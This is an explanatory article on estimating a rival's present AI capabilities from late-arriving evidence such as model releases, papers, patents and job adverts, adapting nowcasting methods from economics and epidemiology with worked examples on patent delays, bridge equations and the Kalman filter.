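# Estimating a rival's current AI capabilities from late evidence

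## What is being estimated, and when the evidence arrives

Estimating a rival's current AI capabilities means working out, from outside, what the best AI models of another country or company can do today. Governments do this to plan defence and export policy, and companies do it to judge how long they have before a competitor matches a product. The main difficulty is that the evidence is always somewhat out of date. An analyst who asks in December 2026 what a rival's best model can do that month must rely on papers, patents, job advertisements, chip purchases and released models, all of which describe earlier months. Analysts borrow methods from economists, who estimate national output before the official figure exists, and from educational testing and intelligence analysis.

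Underestimating a rival leaves a government open to surprise, as happened in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb years before most American analysts expected it. Overestimating a rival can set off a race to close a lead that does not exist, as in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In AI, overestimation could lead a laboratory to cut short its safety tests to catch up with a competitor that is actually behind it.

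### Three dates for one capability

A capability first exists inside the developer, usually when a training run produces a model that has it. Outsiders can see it later, once the developer releases or announces the model, or someone leaks it. The delay is the time between these two dates. At some point someone also measures the capability by running the model on a fixed set of tasks and publishing the scores.

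The American company Anthropic published all three for one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long document of test results, staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. The card, which included the scores, came out six weeks later, on 7 April. Even here the first date is approximate, because the company had seen signs during training that the model would be strong, and it ran a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use it widely. The second date depends on who the outsider is. Anthropic had already given the model to outside testers, including government organisations, so some officials knew of it before the public did. Anthropic decided against a general release because Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered the model only to partners that maintain important software.

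Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed it well below the newest American models at hacking tasks. It did better on general ability. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world shortly after its release, as ABC News reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026). By mid-September, newer models from four American companies had overtaken it and it stood ninth, so the July ranking was out of date within about eight weeks.

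The table adds two more Chinese models. DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April 2026, and CAISI (2026) evaluated the Pro version that month. Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and published its own scores when it launched the model on 16 November, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

| Model | Existed inside the developer | Outsiders could see it | First measurements |
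|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | In use by 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April, by Anthropic |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Some time before the April preview | April 2026 | April, by CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Some time before 16 July | 16 July 2026 | July, by Artificial Analysis and others |
| Qwen4-Max | Some time before 11 November | 11 November 2026 | 16 November, by Alibaba |

These models were measured within days or weeks of being seen. The first column is missing information because an outsider can learn from a release only that the model already existed.

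### Nowcasts, forecasts and backcasts

Economists use the term "nowcasting" for estimating something that has already happened but that nobody has yet measured. Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010), in *Nowcasting*, define it as predicting "the present, the very near future and the very recent past". They note that economists, unlike weather forecasters, have to forecast even the present. Their example is the output of the euro area. In March 2010 the latest official figure covered the last quarter of 2009, and the first estimate for January to March would not appear until mid-May. In the meantime an economist could use industrial production for January, published in mid-March, and business surveys, which came out earlier but were less precise.

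In their notation, *y*ₜ is the quantity of interest at date *t*, and Ωᵥ is all the data available at date *v*. The estimate is E[*y*ₜ | Ωᵥ], the expected value of the quantity given the data. It is a forecast if *t* is later than *v*, a nowcast if the dates are the same, and a backcast if *t* is earlier. A backcast re-estimates a past value using evidence that has arrived since. Bańbura and colleagues also use "nowcast" for dates slightly before or after the present, which does no harm with quarterly output. In a field where a model can drop six places in two months, it is safer to use the word only for the present.

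A forecast of DeepSeek's capabilities estimates how good its best model will be next summer. A backcast estimates how good its best model was last April, using everything learned since. A nowcast estimates what its best model can do now, whether or not anyone outside the company has seen it. Backcasts are by far the easiest of the three, and they are also how people find out whether an old nowcast was right.

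A euro-area nowcaster learns within weeks how large the error was, when a statistical office publishes the figure, and after some years has a long record of errors to learn from. But nobody publishes an official figure for a rival laboratory's capabilities, and if the laboratory never releases the model, there may never be a figure of any kind.

### What "capability" covers

An analyst first needs a target that somebody could later check. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) separates the target, the thing to be estimated, from the indicators, which are variables with enough data to show a trend. Its example of a good target comes from chess. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in the best chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would pass the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov,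 in 1997. Forecasts of "machine intelligence" in general had no such scale and mostly did badly. The question "How good is China's AI?" also lacks a scale until someone narrows it.

A model's capability at a task can be defined as how reliably it completes the task when competent people, with suitable tools and a stated budget, try to get the best out of it. By this definition, a model's capability can differ from task to task. Alibaba's own charts, as Stan reports them, put Qwen4-Max slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test, DeepSWE, by 75.7 to 74.2. On another, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 48.5 against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. Whether Alibaba has caught up with Anthropic therefore depends on which test the analyst picks, and these scores show at most that the two are about level at some kinds of programming. Alibaba also says that the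 average cost of a task on its internal office-work test fell from $4.43 with the previous model to $1.67. A rival that can do the same work for less than half the money has made an improvement that wouldn't show up in a score alone.

A rival's AI capabilities are easy to confuse with its inputs, meaning the computing power (compute), skilled staff, data and money that go into making a model. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) lists tracking inputs as a separate task from assessing what systems can do, and later events have supported that distinction. American-led export controls have kept the most advanced chips out of China, yet in January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model came close to American models at lower cost. The US government also accuses Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation, which means training models on the outputs of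 stronger ones. To the extent that this is true, a laboratory can be more capable than its chips would suggest. An estimate from inputs is still useful, since some things are hard to do without a great deal of compute, but it gives only a range of possible capabilities.

Deployment is how widely people use a model. In April 2026 only a small group of partners could use Mythos Preview, the most capable model Anthropic had built, so an analyst who ranked models by number of users would have missed it. Intent is what the owner means to do with the model, and test scores don't measure it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders so they could repair their software, while acknowledging that the same skill would help attackers. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that could help someone find software flaws and turn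 them into weapons.

A rival that is careful about misuse may release a less capable model than it could build. Alibaba says it removed data aimed at improving attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training. Low hacking scores for that model would measure what Alibaba chose to release, and would give at most a lower bound on what its engineers could build if they wanted to.

### What each side can see of the other

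Most of the published evidence concerns the United States and China, whose laboratories differ in what they let outsiders examine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, defines an open-weight model in *Open-weight models* as one whose core parameters the developer makes public. Anyone with enough computing power can download such a model and test it however and as often as they like, without the developer's help or knowledge. A closed model stays on the developer's machines, and outsiders can at best send it requests through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that the developer can monitor, change or cut off.

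Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, publish model weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models closed. American analysts can therefore examine Chinese models more directly than analysts in Beijing can examine American ones. Analysts in Beijing must rely on API access, where the American company permits it, and on whatever that company chooses to publish. The Mythos Preview card, for example, runs to more than 240 pages, but a reader in Beijing could not rerun any of its tests.

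The Chinese half of this contrast is less settled than it looks, because Alibaba has published the weights of its largest models for only one generation. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, was the first model in the Max line to have its weights published, according to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba then kept Qwen4-Max closed, which Stan presents as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, though the company still plans to publish the smaller Qwen4 models.

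Official policy may push others the same way. In July 2026, Chinese authorities discussed new export limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source that same month, and some observers thought this settled the matter. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagreed, noting that Xi's next point was about security and control and that Beijing had not decided how to balance these with openness. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that a draft rule of 16 October could restrict exports of models with two trillion parameters or more, a size that both Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed. The draft does not cover access through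 APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If the final rule treats a public download as an export, foreign analysts could still query the largest Chinese models through APIs but could no longer download them.

On the American side, the larger problem is that outsiders cannot reach some models at all. The frontier is the set of most capable models that exist at a given date, and the public frontier counts only the released ones. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model, still months from release, that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Companies delay releases for safety testing, among other reasons, and a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner if competitors do not have it. American policymakers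 could not see these models either, according to the article, so an analyst in Washington who compares the two countries may have to estimate the capabilities of both.

### How late the good evidence is

A released model is far more direct evidence of a rival's AI capabilities than patents, citations or publication counts, and the strongest Chinese models have lately been measured in the month of their release. Much writing on this subject assumes that the best indicators are years out of date. Some indicators are that late, because patent offices take years to grant patents and citations to a paper build up slowly. Publication counts by country were among the better tools available in 2021, when Whittlestone and Clark suggested using them to compare national strength in AI.

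A rival's unreleased systems remain hard to assess. Whittlestone and Clark imagined governments testing commercially available systems with no more access to company information than an ordinary customer has. An official limited to such testing would not have known in March 2026 that Mythos Preview existed, and in May would have known of it only by reading about it. Staged releases make assessment harder still. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to businesses only, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

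Holding models back also distorts comparisons between countries. CAISI compares the most capable *released* models on each side, and on that basis it put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI (2026), comparing open with closed models on a different scale, found an average of four months. Neither number is the gap between what the two sides have in their buildings. To get from one to the other, an analyst needs each side's release delay, the time between a developer having a model and the public being able to use it:

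gap between all models = gap between released models + American release delay − Chinese release delay

Suppose that American developers hold a model for three months before release and Chinese developers for one (both figures are invented). A Chinese model released in April 2026 that matches an American one released in August 2025 appears to be eight months behind. But the American model existed by May 2025 and the Chinese one by March 2026, so the real gap is ten months. If both sides wait equally long, release dates give the correct gap.

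The delay between a model first working and its release is hard to find because developers seldom publish the earlier date. Analysts can calculate delays only for models that were eventually released, which leaves out any that a company keeps for its own use. On any given day, the rival's best model may be one of those.

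## How late papers, patents, hiring and model releases are

A laboratory with an unreleased model still publishes papers, files patents and advertises jobs. These become public after delays that range from less than a day for a job advert to more than five years for some patent statistics. An analyst who knows the usual delay can date the evidence correctly and can sometimes estimate how much of it has yet to appear.

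### Papers

A paper records a result that its authors chose to make public. In AI the first public version is usually a preprint, a manuscript that authors post online before peer review. Preprint servers normally post a manuscript within days, so most of the delay comes from the weeks authors spend on final experiments and writing. Formal publication takes longer. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, takes submissions in May and meets in December, and journals can take a year or more.

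Citations are the last of this evidence to arrive. Analysts want them because a count of papers doesn't measure their quality, and China's cash incentives for publishing appear to have produced many weak papers. *An Open-Source Method for Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing*, Schmid's RAND Corporation report for the US Department of Defense, counted the citations that AI articles from 2017 and 2018 had received by 29 August 2019. Of the 40,988 articles, 48% had none, and seven citations were enough to reach the top tenth. Articles from 2015 needed eighteen by the same date. The youngest articles were eight months old, so a place in the top tenth depended partly on how quickly other researchers had noticed the work.

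Some results never become papers. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. An analyst can adjust for a fixed six-month delay, but not for results the company never publishes. Schmid warns that his method may fail in fields such as nuclear engineering, where much of the progress is secret. Leading AI laboratories are probably closer to that level of secrecy now than in 2018.

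### Patents

A patent's priority date, when the applicant first files anywhere in the world, is the date nearest to the invention. The OECD's *Patent Statistics Manual* (2009) recommends counting patents by that date. Patent offices generally don't publish an application until 18 months after the first filing. Until 2001 the US office published only the patents it granted.

A patent applicant has a year from the first filing to apply abroad. Many use the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which lets them file a single international application and wait until about 31 months after the first filing to decide which countries' or regions' offices to pursue. Schmoch (1999), in *Impact of international patent applications on patent indicators*, found that publications of such applications in European Patent Office (EPO) records peaked around the 24th month and again around the 34th, and very few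 came later.

Granted patents are later still, since examination takes three to five years on average. The OECD also counts "triadic families", inventions whose owners applied for patents in Europe and Japan and won one in the United States. These inventions are usually valuable, because owners pay three sets of fees only when they expect a return, but complete counts take about three years or more. Dernis (2007), in the OECD working paper *Nowcasting Patent Indicators*, puts the delay at more than five years for some ways of computing the statistics.

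Counting patents by year of grant makes the figures look more recent, but it mixes inventions from many earlier years. Moran (2006), in *Lies, damn lies and innovation*, describes how odd it looked to readers that the OECD's 2005 compendium, which dated each patent by its invention, gave European figures for 2002 and American ones for 2000. Counting by grant would have shown a decline in innovation that wasn't happening, because the number of patents the EPO granted fell every year from 1994 to 2000 while the number of applications rose. The choice of date can also reverse a ranking. Among EPO patents with a first filing in 2000, Germany had 29% of the OECD total and the United States 18%, but among patents the EPO granted in 2000, the United States had 26% and Germany 21%.

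Patents also miss inventions that a company keeps secret, because an applicant has to publish the method. A laboratory that finds a better way to train models has little reason to patent it, since a rival could copy the published method inside its own data centre without anyone noticing.

### Hiring

Outsiders can read a job advert the day the company posts it, and the advert may even come before the capability. For example, a company that advertises for engineers to run a large new cluster of chips has probably not trained anything on that cluster yet. But adverts are evidence only of inputs and intentions, and they are imperfect evidence because companies leave old ones online, advertise posts that they never fill, and approach the most sought-after researchers directly.

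Staff lists show who has joined. Analysts usually build them from profiles on professional networking sites, which people update weeks or months after a move, if at all. Coverage of China is poor, partly because LinkedIn, the largest of these sites, closed its last Chinese service in 2023. Career records built from the affiliations on papers lag even more, because an affiliation changes only when the person next publishes. A researcher who joins a secretive laboratory and stops publishing may be listed at their old university for years. None of these sources shows when a company moves its existing engineers onto a new project.

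### Model releases

Developers usually release a model to outsiders weeks to months after it first works. Claude Mythos Preview was announced six weeks after it first worked. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. A release can also understate what the developer has, because companies often release a smaller or more restricted version of their best model.

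The table lists the indicators in rough order of delay. The delay for papers runs from the result, and for patents from the first filing, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Indicator | Event it records | Usual delay | Source or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job advert | A plan to hire | None once posted | Date on the advert |
| Preprint | A result that its authors chose to publish | Weeks | Common practice; no systematic figure |
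| Model release | A developer letting outsiders use a model | Weeks to months | Dates from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Staff profile | A person joining or leaving | Weeks to months, sometimes never | Common practice; no systematic figure |
| Conference paper | A result that reviewers accepted | About seven months from submission | NeurIPS calendar |
| Patent application | An invention worth protecting | 18 months | OECD |
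| International application reaching the EPO | A decision to seek protection in Europe | Up to 35 months | Schmoch |
| Highly cited paper | Influence on other researchers | Two years or more | Inference from Schmid's citation counts |
| Triadic family | An invention worth protecting on three markets | About three years or more | OECD |
| Granted patent | An examiner's approval | Three to five years | OECD |
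| Slowest patent statistics | Depends on the method | More than five years | Dernis |

### What national scorecards count

Several organisations turn these records into comparisons between countries. Schmid's method for RAND uses four metrics, which an analyst can calculate for almost any field of technology:

- **High-impact publications** are a country's papers in the most-cited tenth worldwide.
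- **Network density** is the number of collaborations between a country's publishing organisations, divided by the number of possible pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* organisations. A hundred organisations could form 4,950 pairs.
- **Quality-adjusted patents** are a country's patents multiplied by its average family size and divided by the world's average family size. A patent's family size is the number of countries in which its owner has filed it.
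- **Organisational capacity** is the number of organisations that produced at least one patent plus the number that produced at least one paper.

In 2017 and 2018, the United States came first in AI on every metric except patents, where China led. China had 18,646 AI patents with an average family size of 1.1, and the United States had 3,442 with an average of 2.3. Adjusting for quality reduced China's lead from 5.4:1 to 2.9:1. Schmid did not combine the four metrics into a single score because the ranking can change with the weight given to each.

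The patent figures for 2018 were incomplete when Schmid collected them. He ended a separate chart of patents that combine AI with cybersecurity at 2017 for that reason, but included 2018 in the main comparison. If Chinese and American patents reach the database at different speeds, the missing ones distort the ratio between the two countries as well as the totals. The method also leaves out technology that a country obtains from abroad through trade, espionage or theft, so it would miss any benefit from distillation. Organisational capacity is the most outdated of the four measures, because it rests on the assumption that more organisations are better, and today a few companies train nearly all of the strongest models.

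The *Country Activity Tracker* is more current because the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of a research centre at Georgetown University, updates its underlying data at least once a quarter. The tracker counts AI research papers, AI patents and private investment in AI companies. It groups patents into families so that each invention counts once, and credits each family to the country where the owner first filed. ETO warns that recent counts are incomplete, especially for patents.

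The tracker has other gaps that do not fill in with time. Its papers come mainly from English-language sources, so it misses many Chinese-language ones. Its investment figures cover private deals such as venture capital and exclude publicly traded companies, so they leave out what Alphabet, Microsoft and Alibaba spend on their own AI work. These are among the companies that an analyst of the US–China gap most wants to follow.

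*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, Stanford University, 2024) combines 42 indicators for 36 countries into one index, an approach that Schmid avoided. The team set the weights after consulting a panel of experts, and users can change them. The ranking published in November 2024 covered 2023 and put the United States first, China second and the United Kingdom third. The indicators include public opinion and education, which matter for a country's AI industry but reveal little about its best model.

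### Scaling up a partial count

Late data are easier to handle when they are late in a regular way. If an analyst knows what share of patents is normally visible at a given age, the simplest correction is to divide the count by that share:

estimated total = number visible so far ÷ share normally visible at that age

Epidemiologists also have to work from late reports. *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak* (Höhle and an der Heiden, 2014) deals with a wave of dangerous *E. coli* infections in Germany in 2011. Officials needed to know each day whether the outbreak was still going on, but days passed between a patient falling ill and the report reaching the national database. A drop in the latest counts could mean fewer infections or just reports that had not arrived yet. Statisticians call these missing cases "occurred but not yet reported" events.

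The analyst works with a table that has one row for each date on which events happened and one column for each length of delay. *Mathematical methods for baselinenowcast*, the documentation for nowcasting software, uses *X*ₜ,𝒹 for the number of events from date *t* that reached the database after delay *d*. The final total for date *t* is the sum of its row up to the longest delay, *D*. Recent rows are incomplete because their longer delays have not yet passed, so the filled cells form a triangle.

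The same kind of table works for patents, with filing dates as the rows. The table below shows fictional AI patents that a rival country filed in December of four successive years, as an analyst would see them in December 2026. For simplicity, every patent appears within four years.

| Filed in | Appeared in first year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year | Visible so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
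| December 2022 | 20 | 220 | 120 | 40 | 400 |
| December 2023 | 23 | 253 | 138 | not yet | 414 |
| December 2024 | 25 | 275 | not yet | not yet | 300 |
| December 2025 | 12 | not yet | not yet | not yet | 12 |

The recent counts in the last column are incomplete, which makes filings appear to collapse. To correct them, the analyst calculates how much a count normally grows from one year to the next, using every row old enough to show that growth. The first three rows together had 68 visible patents after one year and 816 after two, a factor of 12. The first two rows grew from 516 in total after two years to 774 after three, a factor of 1.5. The top row grew from 360 to 400 in its last year, a factor of 1.11. Multiplying 1.5 by 1.11 gives 1.67, so a two-year-old count is normally 60% complete. Multiplying that by 12 gives 20, so a one-year-old count is normally 5% complete.

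After correction, the 300 visible patents from December 2024 become 300 ÷ 0.6 = 500, the 414 from 2023 become 460, and the 12 from 2025 become 12 ÷ 0.05 = 240. Corrected filings rise from 400 to 460 to 500, then seem to halve.

The estimate of 500 is fairly reliable, but the estimate of 240 is not, for two reasons. First, counts vary by chance. A count of *n* independent events typically varies by about the square root of *n*, which is 17 (6%) for a count of 300 and about 3.5 (29%) for a count of 12. Chance alone could therefore put the second estimate anywhere from about 170 to 310. Second, the share itself may be wrong. If the true share for the older filings were 63% instead of 60%, the estimate would fall only from 500 to 476. The same three-point error in the newer share, 8% instead of 5%, would cut the estimate from 240 to 150.

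The apparent halving may not be real. In earlier years 20 to 25 patents appeared in the first year, so chance is unlikely to explain a count of 12. The country may have filed far fewer patents, or its patent office may have slowed down. If only 2.5% of filings had appeared instead of 5%, 12 visible patents would mean 480 filings and hardly any decline. To tell a drop in filings from a slower office, an analyst would have to check whether the office's patents in other fields were also late.

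Recently filed patents make the usual delay look much shorter than it is. Of the patents filed in December 2025, for example, every one that is visible a year later took less than a year to appear, because the slower ones are still hidden. Statisticians call this right truncation. Fast growth has a similar effect, because the patents that appear this month include many recent filings that came through quickly and relatively few old ones that came through slowly. AI patenting grew quickly in the 2010s, above all in China, so this bias is a real risk here. Using older filing dates with complete records avoids both problems, as long as the delay has not changed since.

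The delay before patent applications appear can change substantially in five years, as Schmoch's data on international applications show. Of the applications with a first filing in January 1988 that eventually went to the EPO, 37% took the faster route and appeared around the 24th month. For those from January 1993, the share was 21%, because more applicants were choosing the longer route. An analyst who assumed that 37% of the newer group had also appeared by then would have estimated a total 43% too low.

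### The OECD's patent nowcasts

Dernis worked on two OECD patent series, applications to the European Patent Office (EPO) and triadic families. The EPO series was late mainly because of the international route. Statisticians could see an international application after 18 months but had to wait almost three years to learn whether the applicant had pursued a European patent. Counting every international application as soon as it was visible would have been quicker. But Khan and Dernis (2005), in *Impact of Patent Co-Operation Treaty Data on Epo Patent Statistics*, found that this overstates the European total and favours countries outside the European patent system. According to Schmoch's figures, counting every international application that named the EPO would have overstated the 1994 total by 20%.

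The OECD's solution was to predict the late step from the earlier one. The transfer rate is the share of international applications that go on to the EPO. Statisticians take last year's rate, or the average of the last two years, and apply it to this year's international applications:

estimated EPO applications = direct applications + (transfer rate × international applications)

This gives an estimate for two years ago. A second step uses last year's partial data to estimate that year's direct and international applications, then repeats the calculation. Dernis reports robust estimates for years as recent as two years ago, instead of four. For triadic families, the limit is three years ago and possibly two, according to the OECD's manual.

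Schmoch had tested the same idea eight years earlier by pretending to be a statistician in December 1996. At that point the number of applications from 1994 that had transferred to the EPO was not yet known. There were 36,703 direct applications from that year and 36,555 international ones that named the EPO, and the 1993 transfer rate was 66.6%. The estimate is 36,703 + 0.666 × 36,555, or about 61,040. The true figure turned out to be 61,209, so the method missed by 0.3%. Schmoch also tried simple trend lines and compared the results for 29 countries:

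| Method for estimating 1994 | Error in the total | Standard deviation of the errors for single countries, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from 1992 and 1993 | −1.0% | 48.7 |
| Straight line through 1990–1993 | −4.5% | 17.0 |
| Transfer rate of 1993 | −0.3% | 8.6 |
| Average transfer rate of 1991–1993 | −0.5% | 6.8 |

The last column is more useful for estimating a rival. The 1993 transfer rate gave errors of 0.2% for the United States, 0.5% for Germany and −0.6% for Japan. The error was −6.1% for South Korea, then a much smaller applicant, −20.1% for Poland and −23.8% for Luxembourg. Dernis also found small countries and emerging economies hard to predict, in both level and growth. An analyst estimating one Chinese company's AI patents in one year is working with a small count that may be growing erratically, so Poland's error is a better guide than Germany's.

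Transfer rates also vary a lot between countries. In 1994 applicants took 43% of New Zealand's international applications on to Europe, compared with 63% of American ones and 78% of German ones, so Schmoch estimated each country separately. The rate can also change quickly. It fell from 90% in 1985 to 71% in 1986, while applicants were still changing how they used the international route. Applying the 1985 rate to 1986 would have overestimated that year's transfers by about a quarter.

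The OECD's manual lists other methods. Patent offices also extend past trends, and the European and Japanese offices survey applicants about their plans for up to three years ahead. Surveys detect a change in behaviour sooner, but in normal times their forecasts may be slightly less accurate than those based on past data. Other models use research spending or national output, an approach economists have developed much further for estimating growth.

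All of these methods estimate a number that will eventually appear in a database, so researchers could check their errors exactly. But even a perfect nowcast of patents would be a poor measure of a rival's AI capability. Filing is cheap, and in Schmoch's data applicants dropped about a third of international applications before they reached Europe. China led by almost three to one in quality-adjusted AI patents for 2017 and 2018, but its laboratories did not pull ahead, and CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 lagged by eight months.

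Patents and papers are more useful for showing where a rival is putting its effort. In *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) argue that data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions, and note that forecasts have generally done better when they add human judgement. They used citation patterns to find fast-growing groups of papers with links to the US Department of Defense, then asked AI researchers what the work might lead to. An analyst could use corrected patent counts the same way. If a rival's filings on networking for AI chips doubled in a year, the analyst would have good reason to ask specialists whether the rival was preparing to train larger models, and to look for the data centres.

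## How economists estimate the present

Economists who nowcast gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, have kept public records of their errors for more than a decade. For anyone who wants to borrow a method for estimating a rival's AI capabilities, these records are the best evidence of when such methods work and when they fail.

### Why GDP needs a nowcast

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates GDP growth for each quarter three times. For July to September 2026, BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) came out on 29 October, four weeks after the quarter ended, and put growth at 3.4%. This is an annual rate, meaning how much the economy would grow in a year at that quarter's pace. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports that BEA raised its estimate to 4.3% on 25 November. The third estimate is due on 23 December.

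Monthly figures arrive sooner, but on different days. The release calendar on the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* page, the home of a nowcasting model at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, gives these dates for evidence about July 2026:

| Evidence about July | Scheduled date | Days after the end of July |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of purchasing managers in manufacturing | 3 August | 3 |
| Retail sales | 14 August | 14 |
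| Industrial production | 18 August | 18 |
| Full report on foreign trade | 3 September | 34 |
| First GDP estimate for July to September | 29 October | 90 |

A survey of managers comes out first, but it records only whether they think business is getting better or worse. A trade report, which measures actual goods and services, comes out a month later. So on any given day, an economist might have three months of data for one series, two for another and one for a third. Economists call this uneven coverage the "ragged edge" of the data.

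Statistical releases can also miss their scheduled dates. When the US government shut down in October 2025, the construction figures due on the first day did not appear, according to investingLive's *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Q3 estimate 3.8% vs 3.9% prior* (2025). BEA published its first estimate of July to September GDP on 23 December, almost two months late.

### Bridge equations

A bridge equation is a regression that links a quarterly figure to monthly ones. The Atlanta Fed's model, GDPNow, splits GDP into 13 components, nowcasts each from much of the same monthly data that BEA will use, and adds up the results. Higgins (2025), *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*, written by the model's creator, works through an example from early October 2025. It estimates business investment in buildings, excluding mines and wells, when July was the only month of the quarter with construction spending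 data.

1. GDPNow first fills in August and September. It uses an index of the economy's general momentum, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and stood at −0.14 for August and −0.31 for September. Each point on the index adds 10.62 points to the annual growth rate of construction spending in that month, so September's reading took off about 3.3 points.
2. It adds the three months together and compares them with April to June. Construction spending had fallen at an annual rate of 6.8%.
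3. The bridge equation turns this into growth in the GDP component: 0.95 + 0.97 × (−6.8) = −5.6%.

If the two series matched perfectly, the constant would be 0 and the slope 1. The series match closely, with a correlation of 0.97 since 1985.

Adding wells and mines gave −6.3% for all business structures. GDPNow then took a weighted average of this and −1.7% from a model that uses only past quarterly figures, and arrived at −5.8%. The bridge equations had a weight of 88%, up from 21% on 31 July, when almost no data for the quarter existed.

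Not every component has good monthly data. Higgins rates the match as "low" for intellectual property products, which include software and research, and GDPNow estimates that component partly from employment in related industries. This is the part of GDP closest to AI development, and it has the weakest monthly data for a bridge equation.

### Mixed-frequency regression

A bridge equation needs a forecast for every missing month, and it gives each month in the quarter equal importance. Mixed data sampling (MIDAS), which Ghysels, Santa-Clara and Valkanov introduced in 2004, avoids both by putting the monthly or daily readings straight into the quarterly regression:

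*y* = β₀ + β₁ × (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ) + error

Here *y* is growth in the quarter, *x*₁ is the latest reading of the indicator, *x*₂ is the one before it, and the weights *w* add up to 1. A quarter has about 63 trading days, and thirty years contain only 120 quarters, so a regression with a separate weight for every day would mostly fit noise. MIDAS instead makes the weights follow a smooth curve that depends on one or two numbers. In a common version, *w*ₖ is proportional to exp(θ₁*k* + θ₂*k*²). If θ₁ is −0.5 and θ₂ is 0, three monthly readings get weights of about 51%, 31% and 19%, from latest to earliest.

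With monthly data there are only three weights per quarter, so economists can also estimate each weight freely, which is called unrestricted MIDAS. When some months are missing, they fit a separate regression for each stage of the quarter, using only the data normally available by then. This requires many regressions, one for each indicator at each stage, and economists then have to combine the results.

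### One hidden state, many noisy indicators

Surveys, payrolls, factory output and retail sales tend to rise and fall together. The dynamic factor model treats this shared movement as the effect of something nobody observes directly, the factor, which can be thought of as the underlying state of the economy. In its simplest form the model has two equations:

*x*ᵢ,ₜ = λᵢ*f*ₜ + *e*ᵢ,ₜ

*f*ₜ = φ*f*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

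In the first equation, *x*ᵢ,ₜ is the reading of indicator *i* in month *t*, *f*ₜ is the hidden state, λᵢ is how strongly the indicator responds to that state, and *e*ᵢ,ₜ is noise specific to that indicator. In the second, each month's state is a share φ of the previous month's state plus a random shock *u*ₜ.

The Kalman filter, a procedure that engineers first used for tracking and navigation, combines the two. It carries an estimate of the hidden state and a variance, the square of the typical error. Each new reading moves the estimate by part of the surprise, the difference between the reading and the prediction. That part is the gain:

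gain = variance of the estimate ÷ (variance of the estimate + variance of the indicator's noise)

In an invented example, the state is how far growth is above or below its long-run average in percentage points, λ is 1 for both indicators, φ is 0.8 and the monthly shock has a variance of 0.52.

| Step | Calculation | Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | Starting point | 1.00 | 0.75 |
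| Prediction for July | 0.8 × 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.8² × 0.75 + 0.52 = 1.00 |
| Survey reads 1.8 (noise variance 4) | Gain 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.20; 0.80 + 0.20 × 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Factory output reads −0.2 (noise variance 1) | Gain 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1) = 0.44; 1.00 + 0.44 × (−1.2) | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The two surprises were about the same size, but the factory figure moved the estimate more than twice as far because it is more reliable. If the factory figure has not arrived, the economist leaves out the last row and uses an estimate of 1.00 with a variance of 0.80, so the ragged edge needs no special adjustment. The variance also correctly measures the remaining uncertainty if the noise variances are right. Economists estimate the noise variances from decades of past data, which a secretive laboratory does not supply.

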